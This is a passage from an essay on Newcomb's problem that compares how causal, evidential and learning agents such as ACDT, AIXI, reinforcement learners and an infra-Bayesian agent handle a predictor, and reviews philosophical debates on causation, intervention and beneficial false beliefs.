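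Adding an arrow doesn't help with this, because the agent makes a decision only if the coin lands tails and gets the reward only if it lands heads, so the heads case has no decision to draw an arrow from. If the game happens often, an ACDT agent can observe that agents who pay on tails get rewarded on heads, and learn to pay. Armstrong considered this too much of a hack and preferred to draw the arrows from the agent's policy or its code. The policy exists whichever way the coin lands, so a graph can connect it to the reward.

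The agent also needs to see outcomes. Armstrong imagines a Newcomb problem in which the agent never sees the money, which may go to a charity that may not exist, and can't tell whether Omega exists. An ACDT agent would have no results to score its causal graphs against, so it could act on such an arrow only by generalising from problems whose results it had seen.

### Learners that never cut an arrow

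Some artificial agents learn which acts lead to reward without building a causal graph. In the discussion of ACDT, one commenter gave the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI predicts the results of its acts from past data and chooses the acts with the highest expected reward. The commenter said it would learn to one-box in a repeated Newcomb problem, because its model would predict that one-boxing makes the money appear.

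ACDT cuts the arrows into the decision, but AIXI's model has none to begin with, so AIXI has no common-cause explanation to reject. Ortega and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, normally leaves the agent out of its own model. An act is an input that selects a probability distribution, so nothing in the model causes it. If the million regularly follows one-boxing, such a model can represent this only as a result of the act.

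This works if the box's contents track the act itself. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, notes that AIXI's framework doesn't allow the reward to depend on the agent's credences about its own choice, and constructs a problem where it does. Omega knows these credences and puts the prize in the first of n boxes that the agent has at most a 1/n chance of choosing. With ten boxes, the agent must expect to miss the prize at least 90% of the time.

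*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners facing an Omega that knows the agent's probability p of taking one box. The transparent box holds 5. Omega puts 10 in the opaque box with probability p, whichever act the agent then draws, and otherwise leaves it empty. One-boxing therefore earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. At p = 0.8 these averages are 8 and 13, so an agent that learns the average reward of each act will shift towards two-boxing. As it does, Omega fills the opaque box less often and both averages fall.

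Bell and his co-authors proved that if such an agent settles on a policy, and keeps exploring enough to estimate its rewards accurately, the policy must be ratifiable. In this game, the ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, which earns 5 per round, while always taking one box would earn 10. Like the earlier agent that explored in a random 1% of rounds, this one has correctly learned that its act doesn't affect the box. ACDT wouldn't find a causal arrow from the act to the box either.

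The paper also covers Death in Damascus, where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that nearly always takes the act with the best average so far can never settle on that policy. Bell and colleagues report that learners that assign values to whole policies instead of single acts usually end up with the best policy, by EDT's standard, among those they consider. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner would compare periods of steady one-boxing with periods of steady two-boxing and prefer one-boxing.

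If Omega instead predicts each act with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, as Bell and colleagues note. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) illustrates this with a simulated underwater robot that decides whether to repair an oil leak while a partner deals with another. Whatever the partner did, not repairing lowered the robot's cost by 1,000. But if the partner's choice matched the robot's with a probability above 0.75, repairing had the lower average cost. Over 10,000 rounds, the learners came to repair when the probability was above 0.75 and not to repair when it was below, and chose more or less at random when it was close to 0.75. They learned the average cost of each act, but the experimenters had fixed the probability of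 a match.

In some environments, rewards depend on more than an agent's present policy for a single choice. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that simulates the agent to check whether it would have acted the same way if all its earlier rewards had been zero. The environment gives a reward of 1 if so and −1 if not. The same act can therefore earn either reward, depending on how the agent would have behaved after a different history, and an arrow from the act to the reward can't represent that dependence.

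### The infra-Bayesian agents of 2026

In May 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presented a working agent that one-boxes when the predictor is accurate enough. Infra-Bayesianism lets an agent leave some possibilities without probabilities. This agent keeps a set of candidate environments and applies the worst-case rule from the previous section to whole policies.

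In the Newcomb experiment, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The agent compared policies that took one box with different probabilities p. A predictor of accuracy a read the policy and filled the box with probability p(2a − 1) + (1 − a), so a policy's expected reward was

10[p(2a − 1) + (1 − a)] + (1 − p)

This rises with p if a is above 0.55 and falls if a is below it. In simulation, the agent's average behaviour over 1,000 episodes matched the best policy throughout.

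| Predictor's accuracy | Reward for always one-boxing | Reward for always two-boxing | Best one-boxing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $5.00 | $6.00 | 0% |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 | any |
| 0.60 | $6.00 | $5.00 | 100% |
| 0.75 | $7.50 | $3.50 | 100% |
| 1.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 | 100% |

The threshold of 0.55 is the same as EDT's for these prizes. The agent's designers gave it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the rule connecting the prediction to the policy, so it didn't learn the threshold by playing. They state that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". The worst-case rule also makes no difference, because the agent knows the whole set-up. It one-boxes because it chooses between policies and knows that the prediction depends on the policy. MacDermott and colleagues' comparison of decision theories shows that a version of CDT that chooses policies would do the same.

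The agents differ a good deal in how much they had to learn for themselves. The table lists ACDT and AIXI as their proponents describe them. Armstrong ran no experiment, but he invited readers to build a neural network that worked like ACDT.

| Agent | Learned from experience | Supplied by the designer |
|---|---|---|
| ACDT | which added arrows fit the record | the cut that disables a common cause before scoring |
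| AIXI in repeated play | that the million follows one-boxing | a model in which acts have no causes |
| Meyer and colleagues' robot | the average cost of each act | a partner whose choice matches at a fixed rate |
| Bell and colleagues' learners | the average reward of each act | a predictor that reads probabilities |
| Infra-Bayesian agent in Newcomb's problem | nothing | the payoffs, the accuracy and the link from policy to prediction |

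The infra-Bayesian agent did learn in another experiment, where it chose repeatedly between two arms and had to work out which was better. One gave a reward with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, but in risky worlds the better arm occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. The agent left the probability of being in a risky world unspecified. When 99% of worlds were risky, its catastrophe rate was 4%, compared with 65% for a Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure that its world was safe. When 99% of worlds were safe, its caution led to a median shortfall of 39.6 from the best possible reward, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs. A similar test in Newcomb's problem would have to let the agent discover the link between its policy and the prediction by varying its policy, without being told of the link in advance.

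## Is an agent that learns the dependence still a causal decision theorist?

Some commenters on Armstrong's post thought he was wrong to blame CDT. One argued that a decision theory takes a model of the world and returns an act. Building the model is a separate job, so an agent that fails to learn something has a bad model, whatever its decision theory. The commenter suggested setting the stakes of Armstrong's game to zero, so that there is nothing to decide, and asking an agent which number Omega won't predict. If Omega will foresee the answer and match it, no agent can answer correctly. Armstrong replied that the CDT agent's model is accurate until the agent has to choose, and that CDT then breaks it. The agent would do better with an inaccurate model in which its decision affected the prediction.

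Sjölander's notation allows an exact statement of both claims. Let B be the agent's model of its situation, A its act, and U(a) the utility it would get if an intervention set the act to a. The two rules are then

EDT: choose the a that maximises E(U | A = a; B)

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(U(a); B)

E stands for expected value, and the B after the semicolon means that the agent calculates it from its own model, right or wrong. Either rule can be used with any model, so the commenter is right that "this agent can't learn" is a complaint about B.

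Armstrong objects to what CDT does with a correct model. To calculate U(a), the agent cuts the link from its character to its choice, so Omega's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison, even though the agent still believes Omega is accurate. The table shows the average winnings when Omega is honest, 99% accurate and able to foresee what each agent will do.

| Rule | Agent's model | Choice | Average winnings |
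|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | correct | one box | $990,000 |
| CDT | correct | both boxes | $11,000 |
| CDT | wrongly has the choice affecting the box | one box | $990,000 |

So the two claims are compatible. A CDT agent can learn everything about an honest Omega, and it will still earn less than one that mistakenly believes Omega is cheating.

Learning and choosing aren't completely separate, though. Sjölander's graph includes an arrow from an agent's decision theory to its model, because someone who follows CDT may, for instance, think harder about causal effects. In repeated play, CDT also helps cause a gap in the agent's model, since an agent that always takes both boxes never sees what happens when it takes only one.

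Sjölander also proposes a way to score decision theories, which is to ask how people would do on average if a policymaker got everyone to follow a given theory. He proves that CDT scores at least as well as EDT if people's models are correct and the theory affects their results only through their acts. Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition, because Omega may be able to tell which theory a player follows. Let Δ be the amount by which a switch from EDT to CDT raises the probability that Omega predicts two-boxing. If Omega is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, CDT's average minus EDT's is

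T − ΔM

CDT therefore scores better only if Δ is below T/M, or 0.001. A player's credence in cheating had to exceed the same threshold before CDT recommended one box, but that credence was about the effect of the act on the box, whereas Δ measures the effect of the theory. A policymaker can use Δ because education comes before the prediction, but a player already looking at the boxes can't.

Sjölander leaves out any arrow from the act to the prediction, calling such an effect logically impossible because the prediction comes first. The ACDT agent adds that arrow after seeing enough matches between its acts and the predictions. If the act really does affect the prediction, the agent is following CDT when it takes one box; otherwise it has mistaken a correlation for a cause.

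### What would make the dependence causal

Michael Dummett first denied, and ten years later accepted, that this kind of dependence is causal. His 1954 paper ends with a man who never finds a bill in an envelope if he says "Click!" before opening it. Dummett held that a cause starts a process that leads to its effect, so a later event can't cause an earlier one. He called the link between the word and the missing bill "quasi-causal", but thought the man should use it anyway, because saying the word is good evidence that there is no bill, and this evidence is "not merely collected but brought about". This was his reply to the objection that the envelope already contains a bill or doesn't, so the word is either useless or unnecessary. In 1964, using the example of a chief who dances for the lion hunters, he dropped the "quasi" and wrote of backward causation.

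His practical advice stayed the same, but a causal decision theorist who accepted his terminology would have had to change what they did. Once each "Click!" costs tuppence, CDT recommends staying silent if the link is only quasi-causal and speaking if it is causal. Price and Liu turn this into a dilemma about what "cause" means.

Suppose a causal decision theorist defines causation without mentioning rational action, for example by requiring causes to come no later than their effects. Under CDT, the man should then ignore a correlation because it fails this definition, and he can reasonably ask why. If people who pay the tuppence keep getting fewer bills, the order of events seems a poor reason to stop paying. Price and Liu think a different definition would face the same problem, because one could imagine another reliable and useful correlation that failed the new definition.

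The theorist could instead say that one thing causes another when it is rational to do the first for the sake of the second. This guarantees that causes matter to action, but it makes CDT useless in a disputed case, because the man would have to know whether paying was rational before he could know whether the word kept bills away.

An agent that has watched a thousand correct predictions may conclude that its choice causes what is in the box. The meaning of this conclusion again depends on how causation is defined. Under the second definition, the agent has concluded only that one-boxing is rational, so it satisfies CDT trivially. Its conclusion is a substantive claim about the world only if causation is defined independently of what is rational, and then it may be false.

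Price and Liu favour defining causation in terms of rational action. They imagine an evidentialist who asks, in each supposed Newcomb problem, whether people who reason as she does end up better off. If a gene causes both smoking and cancer, people who give up smoking to improve their odds have the gene as often as they would have anyway. She sees no benefit in giving up, so she smokes. In Newcomb's problem the one-boxers get rich, so she takes one box and says that her choice causes the million to be there. If someone stipulates that causation works normally in the story, she replies that the normal notion is already in doubt in a story where one-boxers reliably get rich.

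Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, uses a stricter test, on which an outcome depends causally on an act if an expert deciding whether to perform the act would treat the act as evidence for the outcome. To find out which correlations qualify, Price imagines a random device that assigns some players to take one box and others to take both. If the one-boxers still get rich, perhaps because Omega can see the future, the dependence is causal. If the device instead assigned some people to smoke and others not to, both groups would have the gene equally often, so the gene does not depend causally on smoking.

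An honest Omega that reads character fails this test. Price says that even moderately realistic predictors would do dismally at predicting random choices, and groups their games with the smoking gene case, where the advice agrees with ordinary CDT. The evidentialist in Price and Liu's paper could still get rich from such an Omega if it recognised people who reason as she does, so the dependence counts as causal by her test. The ACDT agent would agree with her, because it looks only at its ordinary choices. An agent that accepted Price's stricter test would make some choices by coin toss before adding the causal arrow, and would never add the arrow for this Omega.

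### The thousand dollars left behind

Defenders of an objective notion of causation have a good answer to why it should guide action. They say causal knowledge matters because an agent can use it to work out what it would get by acting differently. Someone who takes one box and finds $1,000,000 could have left with $1,001,000 by taking both. Price quotes James Joyce's verdict that such a player "made an irrational choice that cost her $1,000".

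Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, illustrates the difference between learning of an act and bringing it about. Learning that you own a Rolex and not a Timex gives you evidence that you are rich, but buying the Rolex leaves you poorer than buying the Timex would, because it costs more. Anyone choosing a watch needs to know what buying it would cause, and a two-boxer thinks the same is true of choosing boxes.

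Price and Liu reply that the counterfactual is as disputable as the causal claim. They quote a variant of Dummett's in which a psychologist has put £1,000 in each of two boxes for people expected to open just one, and £10 in each for everyone else. Smith opens both, gets £20, and says that opening one would have got him only £10. Jones answers that if Smith had opened one, the psychologist would have put £1,000 in each. Smith's use of "if" may be the more usual one, but Dummett thought this showed only that Smith had a better grasp of how the word is used. Terence Horgan had made the related complaint in 1981 that two-boxers always end up defending their counterfactuals with more counterfactuals of the same kind.

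But Smith can appeal to more than usage. Suppose a witness who can see into the boxes signals that they are full, and players who then open both regularly leave with £2,000. This is evidence that opening the second box doesn't empty the first, and Jones would need to explain it away. A record of past games shows only what happened to people who chose in the usual way. A causal model also predicts what would happen if a coin or a witness's signal settled the choice, which is useful to an agent that might one day choose that way. This seems to me reason enough to care about objective causation when coins or signals break the link between choice and prediction.

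The dilemma has more force when the link survives every attempt to break it, because insisting on the order of events then begins to look arbitrary. In practice, a causal decision theorist who had seen the link survive so much would probably have at least a one-in-a-thousand credence that the choice influences the box, and so could take one box without settling the definition of causation. The hard case is an agent that is certain of an ordinary explanation, such as an Omega that calculated the coin's flight from yesterday's state of the room. Price would call the resulting dependence causal and Lewis would not, and neither could propose an experiment to settle the disagreement.

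Price thinks Lewis should have conceded here, because Lewis was more flexible about chance. Lewis held that an agent's credence in an outcome should normally equal its known chance, but he allowed an exception for evidence such as seeing the result in a crystal ball. Price imagines a bet on a fair coin that pays $100 for correctly calling heads and $50 for correctly calling tails. Going by the chances, calling heads is worth $50 and calling tails $25. Satan then truthfully reveals that when this player bets, the coin lands tails 99% of the time. Given that information, calling heads is worth $1 and calling tails $49.50, so Lewis's exception seems to favour tails.

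When the player may also decline to bet, however, Satan's information applies only if the player bets. Lewis designed his version of CDT to exclude news that an act brings in this way, so his theory seems to recommend heads. Lewis set aside cases of foreknowledge about chance events, saying he had no firm views on them. Price compares a two-boxer to someone who keeps calling heads because the coin is fair, despite losing each time.

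Price recognises that the comparison is imperfect. A player who calls tails and wins would have won nothing by calling heads, whereas two-boxers say that a successful one-boxer missed out on a thousand dollars. A causal decision theorist could therefore call tails in this game and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but would need a formula that recommends both choices.

### Choosing as intervening

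Interventionists try to avoid the quarrel over rules. Glymour and Meek distinguish an event, such as taking one box, from an action that brings the event about. In a causal graph, this action is an extra variable that sets the choice and has no causes in the graph. If the agent conditions on the choice itself, its credence that the box is full becomes a for one-boxing and 1 − a for two-boxing. If it conditions on the extra variable, its credence stays at p, and the expected value of two-boxing is higher by T. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, therefore treats the dispute over Newcomb's problem as a dispute about what a genuine choice requires.

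An agent could then try to learn whether its own choices are interventions. Stern argues that some versions of Newcomb's problem should convince the player that intervening is impossible, and that in other situations an agent should be unsure. Let i be the agent's credence that its choice is an intervention, whichever act it chooses, and let a be Omega's accuracy about choices that aren't. Glymour and Meek's approach then gives

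V(one box) − V(both boxes) = (1 − i)(2a − 1)M − T

At a = 0.99, the agent should take one box if its credence that it is *not* intervening is above 0.00102. The threshold is the same for a cheat whose trick works 99% of the time, but this case doesn't require anyone to cheat.

Omega's record affects this credence. If Omega would correctly predict an intervention only half the time, each correct prediction multiplies the odds against intervening by 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. Seven correct predictions in a row would raise a credence of 1 in 100,000 to about 0.0012. Few people would start out so confident that their character has no influence on their choices, so most would take one box before the first game.

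The agent uses EDT's formula, which maximises expected value given the act, and it takes one box because doing so is evidence that the box is full. With the same beliefs, Lewis's formula recommends taking both boxes. The agent has kept its rule and responded to the evidence, which looks like the learning Dagon had in mind. But although it has learned that it is predictable, it has acted on that knowledge as an evidentialist would.

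An interventionist who wants to keep CDT's advice has to set i to 1 when choosing, whatever the evidence. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* suggests how this might be justified. An agent makes a genuine choice only if no other factor in the model causes it, and the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, however unlikely it is that the agent is making one. So the agent can believe that Omega has read its character and still deliberate as if that were impossible. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that deliberating as if it were impossible, without believing so, was even worse than believing it.

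Schwarz objects that interventions in the technical sense needn't be anything an agent does. Suppose random electrical fluctuations in a player's muscles sometimes make the player take one box. These fluctuations are interventions because they are independent of the player's character, but the player can't produce them by deciding to. It would be strange to judge the player's decision by what follows such a fluctuation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* also notes that an intervention has no essential connection with human action.

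Schwarz first suggested dropping interventions and having the agent treat "full" and "empty" as two causal models, weighted by its unconditional credences. This approach recommends two-boxing and is more or less Lewis's theory with causal graphs added. In a follow-up, Schwarz doubted that orthodox causal models allow this split when the predictor's success rate is known. With a single model, the agent should expect Omega to have predicted whatever the agent decides, so the decision can hardly count as an outside influence. The interventionist's formula would then recommend one-boxing.

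Interventionists face a further difficulty when an agent has evidence about the effects of its own choice. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* extends their approach to crystal balls and time travellers. Stern uses an example from Nevin Climenhaga to show where problems remain. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random tonight, break down the door if necessary and steal what he can. Your crystal ball shows your door lying flat tomorrow morning. You could kick it down yourself, but you would hurt your foot. If you do, the probability that the burglar picked your house is one in 1,000. If you don't, the burglar is the most likely explanation for the fallen door.

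An agent that updates on the crystal ball in the ordinary way and treats the kick as an intervention will kick down its door, even though the kick doesn't influence which house the burglar picks. As a remedy, Stern proposes that the agent deliberate as though something independent of both the kick and the burglar will bring the door down. He acknowledges that this departs from standard Bayesian updating and may be the start of a new argument against CDT.

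The commenters who said that a decision theory need not cover learning would have to make an exception for this version of CDT, which needs its own rule for updating on evidence. Lewis's formula can work with ordinary updating, provided the agent thinks the door might also fall for some third reason. The formula gives burglary the same weight whether or not the agent kicks the door, so the agent chooses not to kick, to avoid a sore foot.

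### A false belief that pays

Suppose an agent follows Lewis's formula, updates correctly on a misleading record, and becomes convinced that an honest Omega is switching the box's contents. The agent takes one box and, if Omega predicted this with 99% accuracy, wins $990,000 on average. The agent's belief is false even under Price and Liu's redefinition of causation, because Omega never switches the contents.

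Price cites Paul Horwich's observation that an act can be correct given an agent's beliefs and still be open to criticism because those beliefs are irrational. Stern adds that mistaken people, even flat-earthers, need advice too and can look to decision theory for it. By this standard CDT advises the deceived player well, and it would advise a better-informed player equally well by recommending both boxes. The $979,000 difference in their average winnings comes from their different beliefs.

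Other false beliefs would pay just as well. A player who wrongly thinks the thousand dollars is counterfeit, and that spending it would mean prison, will also leave it behind. If Omega foresees this, the player is just as likely to get the million, but nobody would cite the result in defence of CDT. False beliefs can also make EDT look bad. An EDT agent that wrongly thinks Omega guesses by tossing a coin will take both boxes and usually get only a thousand dollars.

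A defender of learning can fairly say that the deceived agent did nothing wrong, since the record favoured the hypothesis that Omega was cheating, given what the agent knew about honest predictors. This answers the charge that a CDT agent must be too stupid to notice a pattern, but not Armstrong's point that the agent does better with an inaccurate model than with an accurate one.

Whether the mistake pays at all depends on what Omega can detect. In Sjölander's graph, the prediction depends on the player's decision theory and on background factors such as age and education, but there is no arrow to it from the player's model. Giving a player a false belief in cheating would then change the choice without changing the prediction. Omega would see a causal decision theorist, predict two-boxing and usually leave the box empty for someone who was about to take only that box. In general, if holding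 the belief raises the probability of a full box by b, the belief is worth

bM − T

This is $979,000 when b is 0.98, and a loss of $1,000 when b is zero. The second case applies to a player who starts to suspect Omega only after it has made its forecast, and whose suspicion Omega didn't foresee.

If Omega can detect beliefs, a CDT agent has a causal reason to come to believe, before the prediction, that Omega cheats. It should pay up to $979,000 for a pill that will convince it of this, just as it would for a binding commitment to take one box. After the prediction, it should refuse the pill even if it is free. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, draws a similar lesson from the toxin puzzle: one can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to perform it. In that puzzle, a billionaire pays people for intending to drink something unpleasant tomorrow,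 whether or not they then drink it.

The agent offered the pill likewise has a reason to hold a belief but no evidence that the belief is true. If it remembers taking the pill, it will know that the pill caused its belief, and ordinary updating should undo the effect. The pill would also have to make the agent forget taking it and keep the agent from checking the box for a trapdoor before Omega makes its prediction.
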